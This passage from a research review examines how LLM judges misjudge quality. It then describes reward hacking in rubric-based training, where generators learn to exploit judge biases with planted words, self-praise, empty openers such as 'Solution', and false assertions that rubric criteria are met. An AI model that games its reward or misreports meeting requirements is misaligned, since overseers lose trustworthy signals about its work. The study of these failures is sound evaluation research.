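The starting points also differ. Heilig started with flat prose and changed many features at once, while Moëll started with celebrated prose and mostly removed one feature at a time. Removing one sign of literary writing may lower the score only a little when many others remain, even if adding several to a bare text raises its score a great deal. With all five of Moëll's edits, the opening of *Beloved* reads: "The house was bad. It had bad feelings. The women knew." This closely resembles Heilig's text about the man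 in the rain. DeepSeek R1 gave the fully edited passages between 2 and 5, so it would probably have given Heilig's original a low score as well.

The result for imagery complicates this explanation. Heilig's added words add many images, yet removing the images from Moëll's passages lowered their scores by only about half a point. Sentence shape may have contributed more to Heilig's results than his word categories suggest, or GPT models may reward imagery more than the two models Moëll tested do.

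The passages' fame may also have kept their scores up. When DeepSeek R1 rated the 30 texts, it named the author or book for four of the five literary passages in its written reasoning. A model that recognises *Beloved* may still recognise it after "spiteful" becomes "mean". Recognition cannot fully explain the scores, because the heavily edited passages lost many points.

To examine this problem, Moëll wrote new passages in the styles of Morrison, García Márquez, Woolf, Kazuo Ishiguro and James Baldwin. The imitations averaged 7.8 and the originals 9.3. Moëll points out that the imitations were also worse writing, so the gap does not measure the effect of fame.

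The differences among the imitations may be more informative. The Morrison imitation, a gothic passage about a barn that remembers screams, averaged 9.0. The Ishiguro imitation averaged only 5.8, and DeepSeek R1 most often classified it as news. Ishiguro's style is plain, so without a famous title or obvious literary signals, the model may have missed the passage's quality. The Ishiguro passage may also have been weaker, since there was only one imitation per author.

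The averages combine very different results for individual authors. The voice edit lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4, while the structure edit lowered Fitzgerald's by 6.2. A different choice of five passages could therefore have changed the order of the larger effects. The QwQ results come from a single run, in which the voice edit alone oddly lowered scores more than all the edits together. This may be partly because the voice average excludes Fitzgerald, for whom a request failed.

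Moëll used one prompt and had no human readers for comparison. The study is good evidence that two models do not score famous prose by its vocabulary alone, but much weaker evidence that they would reject Heilig's nonsense.

### When judges agree for the wrong reasons

DeepSeek R1 and QwQ ranked Moëll's 30 texts in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.805. This agreement does not prove that the judges recognise quality, because they would also agree if they favoured the same superficial features.

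Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, argue that this often happens. At Tencent, they had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 judge the responses of 32 models to 100 writing tasks. Each task had five criteria, which the judges scored from 1 to 10 instead of marking them met or not met. This gave the judges more room than a checklist would to reward fluency or a confident tone.

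One task was to write an investment pitch for an education company in China after 2021. The response projected rapid growth in revenue from after-school tutoring, even though China had banned for-profit tutoring for schoolchildren in 2021. Gemini gave it 9.9 and praised its business formatting, while Claude gave it 9.3 and praised its professional tone. Neither quoted comment mentioned the ban.

Song and colleagues then had the judges follow a four-step procedure:

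1. Before seeing the response, state what an expert would know about the task, including common mistakes.
2. Identify biases that might affect the score, such as being impressed by formatting, and say how to avoid them.
3. Write a rubric for the task from this knowledge.
4. Score the response on each item, cite evidence from the text, and check whether any of the biases affected the result.

Claude's score for the pitch fell to 6.5, and its explanation now cited both the ban and a contradiction within the text, where the revenue per customer did not match the claimed totals. GPT-5.1 gave the pitch 3.7, while Gemini still gave it 9.9 and praised the way it turned "policy constraints into a competitive advantage".

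Across all the tasks, the judges agreed less when they used the procedure. For responses written by DeepSeek-R1, the average correlation between judges fell 34%, from 0.643 to 0.426. For those written by a large Qwen model, it fell 21%, from 0.667 to 0.529. Song and colleagues conclude that much of the earlier agreement came from shared surface cues, and that the new evaluations had more substance.

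Lower agreement does not by itself show better judgment. Judges may disagree more because they no longer share a mistake, but random scoring would also lower agreement. The procedure also changed both the judges' use of knowledge and their rubrics. Each judge wrote its own rubric, so two judges could score accurately and still disagree because one scored the pitch for legal risk and the other for persuasive style.

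When the judges in Song and colleagues' study wrote their rubrics entirely independently, the correlation between them was only about 0.24. Giving them the same headings, with no added knowledge, restored 62% of the total agreement. Song and colleagues argue from this that ordinary evaluations look reliable partly because the judges share a rubric. It also means that losing the shared rubric could explain much of the drop they attribute to surface cues.

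They argue that the scoring was not random, because random scoring should have reduced agreement in every field. Agreement rose by 0.22 in education and 0.27 in academic writing, where professional standards are fairly settled, and fell by 0.06 in literature. But separate rubrics could produce the same pattern, because judges are more likely to write similar rubrics for a lesson plan than for a poem. The drop in literature, the field closest to Heilig's tests, was also small.

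The judges tended to agree less on responses from stronger models. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that surface cues help to identify bad writing but cannot separate good texts from one another. Part of the pattern may be statistical, since correlations tend to shrink when all the texts are of similar quality. The weakest model fits this explanation, because its responses averaged only 1.22 out of 10 and agreement on them was as low as for any other model.

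A training experiment provides more direct evidence, though Song and colleagues call the result preliminary. They report that reward models trained on preferences from the four-step procedure resisted over-optimisation three times as long as those trained on ordinary preferences. Ratings from experts in each field would better test whether the new scores are more accurate.

The pitch is stronger evidence than the fall in agreement, because the ban is a fact that does not depend on any judge's opinion. It is only one example, but two leading judges overlooked a fatal flaw in a polished text, and one of them noticed it after being prompted to recall the relevant law.

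### When the verdict does not follow from the criteria

A judge's explanation may not reveal which features affected its score. In Moëll's study, DeepSeek R1 often praised "precise vocabulary" in good passages, although replacing that vocabulary hardly changed the scores.

Feuer and colleagues measured a similar gap on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from chatbot users. Their judges compared two responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion mattered for the question, and then gave an overall verdict. The team tested how well the judge's own scores on the five criteria predicted that verdict:

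overall verdict = constant + weighted sum of the five criterion scores + unexplained part

They also tried a more flexible formula in which criteria could interact, and kept whichever fitted better. If a judge based its verdicts on the five criteria in a consistent way, little of the variation in those verdicts would be unexplained. The unexplained share was 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 44.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. For QwQ, it was 51.9% when the model reasoned first and about 60% when it did not. A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 had the highest share, at 70.8% with reasoning and up to 90.5% without.

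The unexplained part could come from an unstated preference, perhaps for polish, but it also includes random variation and some legitimate judgment. The prompt allowed judges to weight the criteria differently for each question, since correctness may matter most in a computer program and style in a poem, while the formula applied the same weights to every question. The percentages therefore probably exaggerate how far the verdicts departed from the criteria. Any sensible weighting should still favour a response that does better on most of the criteria, so different weights are unlikely to account for a figure of 90%.

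Rankings on different criteria were also very similar, often with correlations above 0.93, even though completeness and conciseness should often conflict. One likely reason is a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every score. Some of the similarity may also arise because better models are better in several ways at once.

Feuer and colleagues tested older judges on a single benchmark, so their percentages may not apply to current models. Their results still give a reason to look at individual verdicts as well as the final leaderboard. The five criteria explained, on average, less than half of the variation in the original verdicts, but appeared to explain 99.8% of the variation after Arena-Hard Auto converted those verdicts into Elo ratings.

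## Whether judges notice a change in meaning or order

Researchers often test a judge by changing something that should not matter, such as the layout of a response, and checking whether the score stays the same. Inserting a query's words into an irrelevant passage is one such test. A judge that passes may also ignore changes that should matter.

### Two measures of a judge

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, measure the two abilities separately:

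S = verdicts that stay the same ÷ edits that leave the right verdict unchanged

R = verdicts that change ÷ edits that change the right verdict

Whether an edit belongs under S or R depends on what the judge is grading, not on the size of the edit. For example, making a text more formal should affect a verdict on its tone but not on its accuracy.

Suppose a judge approves every text without reading it. Its verdict never changes, so it gets a perfect S of 1, but its R is 0. A judge that reversed its verdict after every edit would have an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both judges are useless and both average 0.5, so a single combined figure would hide the difference between them. Chen and colleagues also prove that every combination of S and R is possible, so a high S gives no information about R.

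Some judges make more errors even after harmless edits. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave computer programs extra comments, which don't affect what a program does. Putting the comment "correct code" at the top of faulty Python programs raised the share that GPT-4o accepted from 37% to 49%. A comment that misdescribed the task lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on correct Java programs from 86.5% to 59.8%.

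R has received less attention. Chen and colleagues believe they were the first to measure it for judges, although *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), published five months earlier, describes a tool that also makes edits that should reverse a judge's decision. Chen and colleagues took more care over who decides whether the verdict should change. They left that decision to people, because a language model may share the judge's blind spots.

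### Claims that go further than the evidence

Chen and colleagues tested whether judges notice when a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. One language model edited sentences to make their claims stronger, and a model from a different family checked that the facts hadn't changed. Three people then compared the two versions of each sentence without knowing which was the original. An edit counted towards R only if at least two of them agreed that the edited version claimed more, which happened for 246 of 288 edits.

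The harmless edits changed the layout, the level of formality or the order of clauses. The team had also planned to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning, but dropped those edits because annotators disagreed about whether the meaning had changed. S therefore does not cover added length, one of the best-known influences on judges.

The seven judges came from seven developers and were mostly small or inexpensive models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout. The team converted each judge's grades into verdicts, using a cut-off that kept S at 0.90 or above. Across four domains, which the paper does not name, the judges averaged S = 0.945 and R = 0.319, meaning that they kept their verdict after about 19 in 20 harmless edits but changed it after fewer than a third of the edits that should have changed it.

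R ranged from 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout to 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how often the judges changed their verdicts after each kind of edit.

| Edit | Verdict changed |
|---|---|
| **Claim covers more cases** | |
| Strengthens a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | 44.5% |
| Extends the claim to a neighbouring field | 44.5% |
| Turns one observation into a general rule | 35.8% |
| Widens the population | 29.9% |
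| **Claim is stated more strongly** | |
| Removes the conditions under which the effect occurred | 37.9% |
| Adds a word such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removes a hedge such as "may" | 21.0% |
| **Harmless edits** | |
| Reorders clauses | 8.4% |
| Makes the wording more formal | 5.3% |
| Changes the layout | 2.9% |

The judges were sensitive to meaning, since they changed their verdicts about six times as often after a real change in meaning as after a harmless change. They also detected claims that covered more cases (R = 0.383) better than claims stated more strongly (0.262). All seven judges showed this difference, although for Llama 4 Scout it was only 0.003.

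Chen and colleagues had predicted the difference, reasoning that deleting a hedge or a condition leaves a fluent sentence with no sign that anything is missing. This explanation would fit judges' general tendency to look for what is present, but the individual results do not support it well. Judges noticed the removal of a condition more easily than the addition of "substantially", even though the added word is visible in the sentence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a different grouping of the edits fits the results at least as well.

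This experiment tests only the calibration of scientific claims. Each edited sentence still makes sense by itself but doesn't fit the evidence. The edits were small, often a single word, and the annotators had the advantage of seeing both versions side by side. With a looser cut-off, the judges would have reacted to more of the real changes but also to more harmless ones. The wide range of R among these seven judges suggests that stronger judges might have a much higher R.

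### Shuffled and contradictory passages

A direct test of coherence disrupts how the parts of a text fit together but keeps most of its content. The simplest method is to shuffle the sentences, which keeps every word and fact. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) tested three automatic essay scorers this way, all of which predate language-model judges. Shuffling changed their scores by only 10%, 2% and 3%.

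Newer judges do better, at least when the prompt asks about coherence. In *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) damaged 500 passages from websites, Wikipedia and Reddit in nine ways, including shuffling sentences, adding contradictions, reversing causes and effects, letting the topic drift and inserting sentences from unrelated documents. Reversing a cause and its effect is close to swapping the roles in a sentence, since both keep the same elements but get the relation between them wrong.

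Qwen3.5-27B then rated each passage using two prompts. The first called for a score from 0 to 10 for logical consistency, flow and overall quality, and defined 0 as incoherent, broken or self-contradictory writing. The second followed G-Eval, an established method that gives the judge a series of evaluation steps. With both prompts, the average score was detectably lower for all nine kinds of damage at their most severe.

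Damage counted as detected only if it shifted the average score reliably more than a harmless paraphrase did. Under the first prompt, the shift for contradictions was 16 standard deviations larger than the usual difference between two samples of undamaged text. A judge that rewarded only expected words would not produce this result, particularly for shuffled sentences.

But the averages can differ clearly even when the judge misses the damage in most passages. Suppose it took two points off one contradictory passage in five and missed the contradiction in the rest. The average would fall by 0.4, which might be easy to detect over hundreds of passages. Liu and colleagues were comparing ways to evaluate whole collections of text, so averages suited their purpose, but someone using a judge to choose between two answers needs the individual scores to be right.

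Individual scores looked much weaker in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (2025), which had six language models rate coherent and incoherent stories from 1 to 7. Llama 3.1 70B separated the two kinds best, but its average ratings for them differed by only 1.66 points. For four of the models, the difference was less than one point. The models' internal activity distinguished the stories better than their ratings did, which suggests that some of the failure came from converting that internal information into a rating.

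Judges' scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. *JudgeSense* (2026) measured how much judges' answers changed when the instructions were reworded and found that coherence scores changed the most. Much of this effect came from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to change its answer than two labels do. Reducing the scores to two categories removed 58.6% of the effect.

### True events in a false order

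An account can also read smoothly and be false as a whole, even though each event in it happened. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) give the example of Amy, who leaves Mike after he is violent and later goes out with John. If an account puts the outing first, the outing appears to have provoked the violence, and the blame shifts to Amy.

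The MontageLie benchmark contains 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes, each with false versions made from the same events. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled them. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new account, adding one event at a time as if it came next in the story. In a sample of 200 false versions, human annotators found that nearly all kept the events intact, changed the overall meaning and read smoothly.

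A change in the order of events is harder to spot when it puts fewer pairs of events in the wrong order, because more of the story remains correct. Five events form ten pairs. Swapping two neighbouring events reverses one of those pairs, or 10%, while reversing the whole list reverses all ten.

Each judge received the original book text or transcript, averaging about 4,200 words, and scored how well a summary agreed with it. The table shows the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen correct summary scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 50.

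| Method | 80–90% of pairs in wrong order | 55–65% | 30–40% | 5–15% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.8 | 66.4 | 63.2 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.8 | 65.8 | 63.1 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.1 | 60.9 | 58.4 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
| FactScore with GPT-4o-mini | 50.9 | 51.1 | 50.2 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | 69.1 | 68.3 | 65.8 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FactScore splits a summary into single facts and has the model check each one against the source, much as a judge checks items on a list. GPT-4o-mini did somewhat better than guessing when it read the whole summary, but no better than guessing when it checked the facts one by one. The model was the same in both cases, so the method probably caused most of the drop. Like a nugget count, FactScore ignores the order of the facts.

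Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore to put the order back into the calculation. It treats events and descriptions separately:

score = share of facts that are events × proportion of events correct × order score + share of facts that are descriptions × proportion of descriptions correct

The order score is 1 minus the proportion of event pairs in the wrong order. If a summary has eight true events and two true descriptions, and 10% of the event pairs are in the wrong order, its score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1, or 0.92. It loses only 0.08, even if the one misplaced event reverses who was to blame. This helps to explain why DoveScore did slightly worse than plain GPT-4o-mini on the hardest versions. Over all versions, DoveScore was only about one point better.

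MontageLie does not isolate coherence, because the false accounts read well and a judge can find the fault only by comparing them with the source. Some errors may therefore come from difficulty following a long transcript. Style may also affect the scores, since people wrote the correct summaries and GPT-4o-mini wrote the false ones. But GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed when the team had the summaries rephrased, so style is unlikely to explain the result.

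The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and the strongest was a small, inexpensive model, so the best judges of 2026 may do considerably better. Researchers are still studying the tactic. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) examines how true fragments can lead models to a false account when they read a feed of posts rather than grade a text.

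### The right clause for the wrong reason

Even when a judge rejects a faulty answer, it may not have found the fault. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) examine this in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* with answers that cite outdated documents. Such an answer can quote a rule correctly and still be wrong because a later rule replaced it.

The main test used 48 cases where a newer RFC replaced an older one. RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards. The judges received a question, an answer, and the title, date and abstract of both documents. They could raise objections, each with a reason from a fixed list, such as "superseded" or "content error". The table shows how many answers out of 48 drew an objection.

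| Judge | Outdated answer, any reason | Outdated answer, right reason | Correct answer, any reason | Correct answer, called outdated or premature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 46 | 10 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 43 | 22 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38 | 37 | 19 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 | 31 | 19 | 0 |

When these judges objected to an outdated answer, they almost always gave the right reason. The unrelated objections were to correct answers that cited the newer document. Shah and colleagues suspect that the question caused these objections, because it used the old document's title while the answer cited a document with a different number and sometimes a different title.

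In a separate case study on Indian rules for rooftop solar power, judges did object much more often than they gave the right reason. Qwen2.5-32B objected to 35 of 42 answers that cited a replaced clause, but gave the right reason for only four. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to all 42 and gave the right reason for 34. These figures are doubtful, however, because a person who applied the scoring rule agreed with the automatic scorer on only 70% of replies in a development set, below the planned 95%. Shah and colleagues therefore do not use the case study as evidence for their conclusions.

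In the pilot for the main test, Gemini had only the citation as evidence. It objected to all 24 outdated answers but gave the right reason for only 11. A judge with too little evidence can therefore reach the right verdict without identifying the error.

The pilot also shows that a judge can appear to catch errors when it is only rejecting old documents, whatever the date in the question. Qwen2.5-32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, about as many as the leading judges. Shah and colleagues then kept the answers but moved the date in each question back to before the replacement existed, which made the old citation correct. Qwen still labeled 43 of the 48 answers outdated or premature. Its verdict hardly changed with the date, much like that of the judge that gives the same answer every time. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced these false alarms to five.

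A short official statement could also outweigh the documents. In another test, the judges received a line from an amendment record from which the team had removed half the replacements. For those 24 documents, the line wrongly listed the old version as still "in force". Gemini caught 23 of the 24 outdated citations from the texts alone, but only one when it also had the record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine, Claude from 17 to nine and Gemma from 13 to none. In most of the missed cases, the judge approved the answer without objection.

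Trusting an official record is reasonable when nothing suggests that it is incomplete. When the team added a warning that the record was incomplete, Gemini caught 22 and GPT-5.5 caught 23, while Claude returned to 17 and Gemma reached only five. But the warning also brought back false alarms about documents that a later document had updated but not replaced. The judges seem to have switched from relying on the record to relying on the texts, rather than weighing one against the other.

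### What validation labels can hide

Judges are usually checked by how well they agree with existing labels. But a judge can match those labels by relying on the same surface cues that can make judges agree with one another. Many sets of labels record which of two responses is better, and the better response may also tend to look different from the other.

Chen and colleagues tested this possibility on five public sets, using simple statistical predictors that could not follow an argument or check a fact. One used only response length, another counted features such as punctuation, digits, capital letters and hedging words, and a third used short character sequences. Four of the sets contain pairs of responses, so guessing would match half the labels. The best predictor matched 54.7% of the labels in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.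 The predictors did little better than chance on the fifth set, HelpSteer2, which rates responses individually.

Trying to remove one cue from a benchmark can create another. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench's designers limited the length of the better answers so that judges couldn't succeed just by preferring longer ones. As a result, choosing the shorter answer is correct for 59.7% of the pairs.

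These figures do not prove that judges rely on surface features. The predictors learned from each set's own labels, while an ordinary judge does not. When the team trained a predictor on one set and tested it on another, which was possible for only two combinations, its agreement beyond chance was much lower. Character sequences also carry some information about content, and people may vote for a longer answer because it is more complete.

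The greater problem is that few of the pairs isolate the changes that judges miss. None of the five sets identifies pairs that differ only in the scope or strength of a claim, so a judge could agree well with the labels and still have a very low R. RM-Bench comes closest to separating content from appearance. It presents each pair in three styles, which probably explains why surface features predicted its labels only slightly better than chance.

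## How generators learn to supply what is credited

GRPO, the training method described earlier, makes a response more likely if it scores above the average of its group. When these high-scoring responses happen to contain an element that the judge overrates, the next batch contains it more often, and the judge credits it more often too.

This loop is hard to study in ordinary training because nobody knows in advance which elements a judge overrates or when a generator will begin to exploit them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by deliberately adding a known preference to the reward in a training environment called CHERRL.

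### A planted preference for a word

CHERRL uses two judges, both running on the model Qwen3.5-27B. One marks each response against the rubric and gives a clean score from 0 to 1. The other checks only for the planted feature. The generator trains on the sum:

biased score = clean score + 0.5 if the feature is present

The score is "clean" only in that it contains no planted bonus. It still comes from a language-model judge, which may have its own biases. In a small check, the score differed from two researchers' grades by 0.095 on average.

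Suppose a generator writes four responses with clean scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the weakest contains the favoured word. A bonus of 0.5 for that word raises the weakest response's score to 0.9 and the group's average to 0.725. GRPO, which would have discouraged that response without the bonus, now reinforces it more than the best one and discourages the other two.

The CHERRL team trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of requests with constraints that a response must follow. On each dataset, the team planted four preferences, each in a separate run: a particular word or phrase ("empower" on VerInstruct and "feel free" on HealthBench), a polite or reassuring closing tone, praise of the response itself, and a fixed structure.

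The team dated the start of hacking to the step at which a large enough share of all responses earned the bonus and a large enough share of the highest-scoring ones contained the feature. It tried 12 combinations of cut-offs, ranging from 16% to 24% for the first share and from 15% to 30% for the second, and took the most common result. The table gives that step and the range across all 12.

| Dataset | Planted preference | Hacking began near step | Range | Odds ratio |
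|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Word or phrase | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Word or phrase | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

In these six runs, the biased score kept rising after hacking began, while the clean score levelled off or fell. The other two runs, with biases toward tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, showed no hacking.

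### Why generators find some shortcuts sooner

The bonus was the same size in every run, yet the generator took about four times as long to exploit self-praise on VerInstruct as to exploit "empower". The team's explanation is that some features tend to accompany good work. It measured this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any hacking had begun:

odds ratio = odds that a successful response has the feature ÷ odds that an unsuccessful one has it

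A response is successful if its clean score is above 0.5. If one successful response in five contains self-praise, the odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. If one unsuccessful response in three contains it, the odds are 1 to 2, or 0.5. The odds ratio is then 0.25/0.5, or 0.5, which is close to the real figures for self-praise.

When the ratio is above 1, training on the clean score alone would already make the feature more common, and the bonus speeds this up. When it is well below 1, responses with the feature tend to do the task badly, so their low clean scores cancel part of the bonus. The table broadly fits this explanation, because the two self-praise runs have the lowest ratios and the latest starts.

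The fit is looser than the team suggests. The team reports that the pattern also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1, but its figures include clear exceptions. With a bonus of 1, the format preference on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the phrase preference on HealthBench (0.95 against 0.87), yet hacking began later for the format (near step 262) than for the phrase (near step 70). The order was also wrong with a bonus of 0.3.

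An odds ratio does not measure how common a feature is. GRPO can reinforce only what appears in a group of responses, so a feature that almost never appears cannot spread, however well it would score. The team suggests that rarity is the likely reason two runs showed no hacking, since models seldom add a warm closing to an instruction-following task or force a medical answer into a rigid structure. Reinforcement also stops once every response in a group contains the feature, because all of them get the bonus and it no longer affects the comparison.

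*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) measures the number of wrongly rewarded responses per training step, which depends on both how often the generator produces the feature and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Its judges compare a final answer with a reference answer, and its loopholes are short strings that a judge sometimes accepts as correct. If a generator writes such a string in 4% of its responses and the judge accepts 10% of those, one response in 250 is wrongly rewarded. In that study's set-up this came to about one per step, or 300 over a full run, which is roughly the scale at which a generator had exploited a deliberately flawed judge. For one judge the expected figure was below 0.17 per step, and the researchers decided that training against it was not worthwhile. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether a generator would eventually have learned to exploit the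 loophole at so low a rate.

### How quickly a shortcut spreads, and what it costs

Once the generator had found a shortcut, how quickly its use spread depended mostly on how easy the feature was to write. On HealthBench, the share of high-scoring responses containing "feel free" rose from 20% to 60% in 18 training steps. On VerInstruct, the share with the favoured format took 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%.

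To test the explanation, the CHERRL team asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature 300 times. It succeeded every time with the words, 99% of the time with the tone, 95% with self-praise and only 66% with the format, which required a strict three-part structure. A larger bonus did not make up for the difficulty. Raising it from 0.3 to 1 made "feel free" spread earlier, but the format still took about 140 steps to gain ten points. Only one of the four features was hard to produce, so the explanation rests on a single case. It is still plausible, and it suggests that generators readily learn mere mention because adding a word takes almost no skill.

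The team then tested the trained models without any bonus. IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions.

| Reward used in training | Trained on VerInstruct, IFBench score | Trained on HealthBench, HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Clean score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for a word or phrase | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for format | 27.3 | no hacking |
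| Bonus for tone | no hacking | 43.2 |

On VerInstruct, the preference for "empower" left the model worse at following instructions than it had been before training. On HealthBench, the model still improved slightly despite the preference for "feel free", but less than half as much as it did with clean training, which suggests that a shortcut can do damage by taking the place of useful learning.

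The loss did not show up on every test. On Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole responses, the VerInstruct model scored 9.5 with the word preference and 10.5 with the self-praise preference, against 8.5 after clean training. The team suspects that Arena-Hard's judge rewards the same features. The differences are small, however, and the self-praise preference lowered the HealthBench model's Arena-Hard score from 10.6 to 8.5.

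### Preferences nobody planted

Some real rubrics come close to awarding a half-point bonus for one word. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a RubricHub rubric for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Another requires two medical names for the injury to appear at least twice each, and a third requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit".

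Other criteria, such as one requiring a response to be well organised, apply to many prompts. A generator that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can meet that criterion each time, whatever the summary contains. Because this habit is credited on thousands of prompts, training can reinforce it far more often than it can reinforce the mention of a fact relevant to only one question.

A preference for particular words has also reached a widely used product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's tendency to mention goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The word was most common in responses to people who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

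The company compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the two words. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored outputs with the words higher. A playful creature metaphor is a reasonable sign of a playful style, so the higher score was probably not absurd in any single case. But repeated rewards over a training run turned the metaphor into a verbal tic.

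The tic then spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. As mentions of goblins became more common in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI also found many examples in the data for supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate chosen responses. Earlier models had generated some of that data, so later models learned the tic from it. GPT-5.5 had the tic even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

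OpenAI does not say whether a language-model judge supplied the Nerdy reward, so the case is a surer example of the mechanism than of a language-model judge causing it. The case also makes Heilig's conjecture about GPT-5's literary prose somewhat more plausible, because it shows that a reward at the same company unintentionally amplified a stylistic feature, but it is not evidence that the rewards for GPT-5 favoured nonsense.

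*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) began with a training run that collapsed. The generator had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step." Such openers usually come before an answer, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, consistently rewarded them on their own, even though it had a reference solution to compare them with.

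Claims about the answer can earn credit in the same way. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a model trained on rubrics increasingly asserted that its responses satisfied the criteria, even when they lacked the required derivation or explanation. When a judge regraded the answers and had to quote supporting text for each criterion, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The new grading prompt was written to resist such shortcuts, so part of the fall may have occurred because it was stricter towards all answers.

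By step 600 of that training, all eight responses earned full marks in 41.2% of the groups. The rubric no longer distinguished a real derivation from the assertion that there was one, and GRPO had nothing to learn from in those groups. CHERRL's generator was slow to learn self-praise, but these results show that a generator can learn a version of it without a planted bonus.

### How much new credit a stronger panel rejects

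Outside a set-up like CHERRL, a rising training score mixes real improvement with undeserved credit. Mahmoud and colleagues separate the two with a measure they call the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

The rejected criteria are the cases of over-crediting that the team sorted into types. "Newly credited" again means accepted since the previous check. Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members accept the first and reject the second, and two of them reject the third. Only the second counts as exploited, because all three members must reject a criterion for it to count, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. A majority rule would also count the third and give 50%, which is why the researchers describe their figures as lower bounds.

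| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weaker judge, almost two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that all three panel members thought the response had failed, up from about 39% at the start. Models two and four times as large also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points, although the panel gave them higher scores overall, so the generator's small size does not explain the rise.

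Chance may account for some of the increase. The generator writes a fresh response at every check, so a criterion can switch from unmet to met even if the model has learned nothing. As real progress slows, these accidental switches make up a larger share of the new credit, and they probably involve borderline criteria that the panel is more likely to reject. The flat rates with the stronger judge only partly rule out this explanation, because those generators kept improving for longer.

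HealthBench is a separate check with its own rubrics and a different grader, GPT-4.1. The generator trained with the weaker judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of what it had gained. The generator trained with the stronger judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450.

So most of the improvement remained even with the weaker judge. The panel's scores for that run follow a similar course, rising from 24.6% to 37.9% in the first 250 steps and ending at 36.0%. The generator learned something useful early in training, but after that it mainly learned to score well with GPT-4o-mini.

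### Longer answers, more claims and more errors

Answers grew longer even with a stronger judge. In the medical run judged by GPT-OSS-120B, the average response went from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, nearly three times its original length. With the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, it grew to about four times the original. Science answers grew less, by a factor of 1.6 with the stronger judge and 2.4 with the weaker one. The model trained on medical rubrics in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also wrote four times as much after training as before.

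The table shows what the extra text achieved in the run with the stronger judge. It gives the share of the available weight that the panel awarded to responses in each category.

| What the criterion checks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A safety warning is included | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| A topic is mentioned | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Certain items are listed | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A specific fact is stated | 21.1% | 33.7% |
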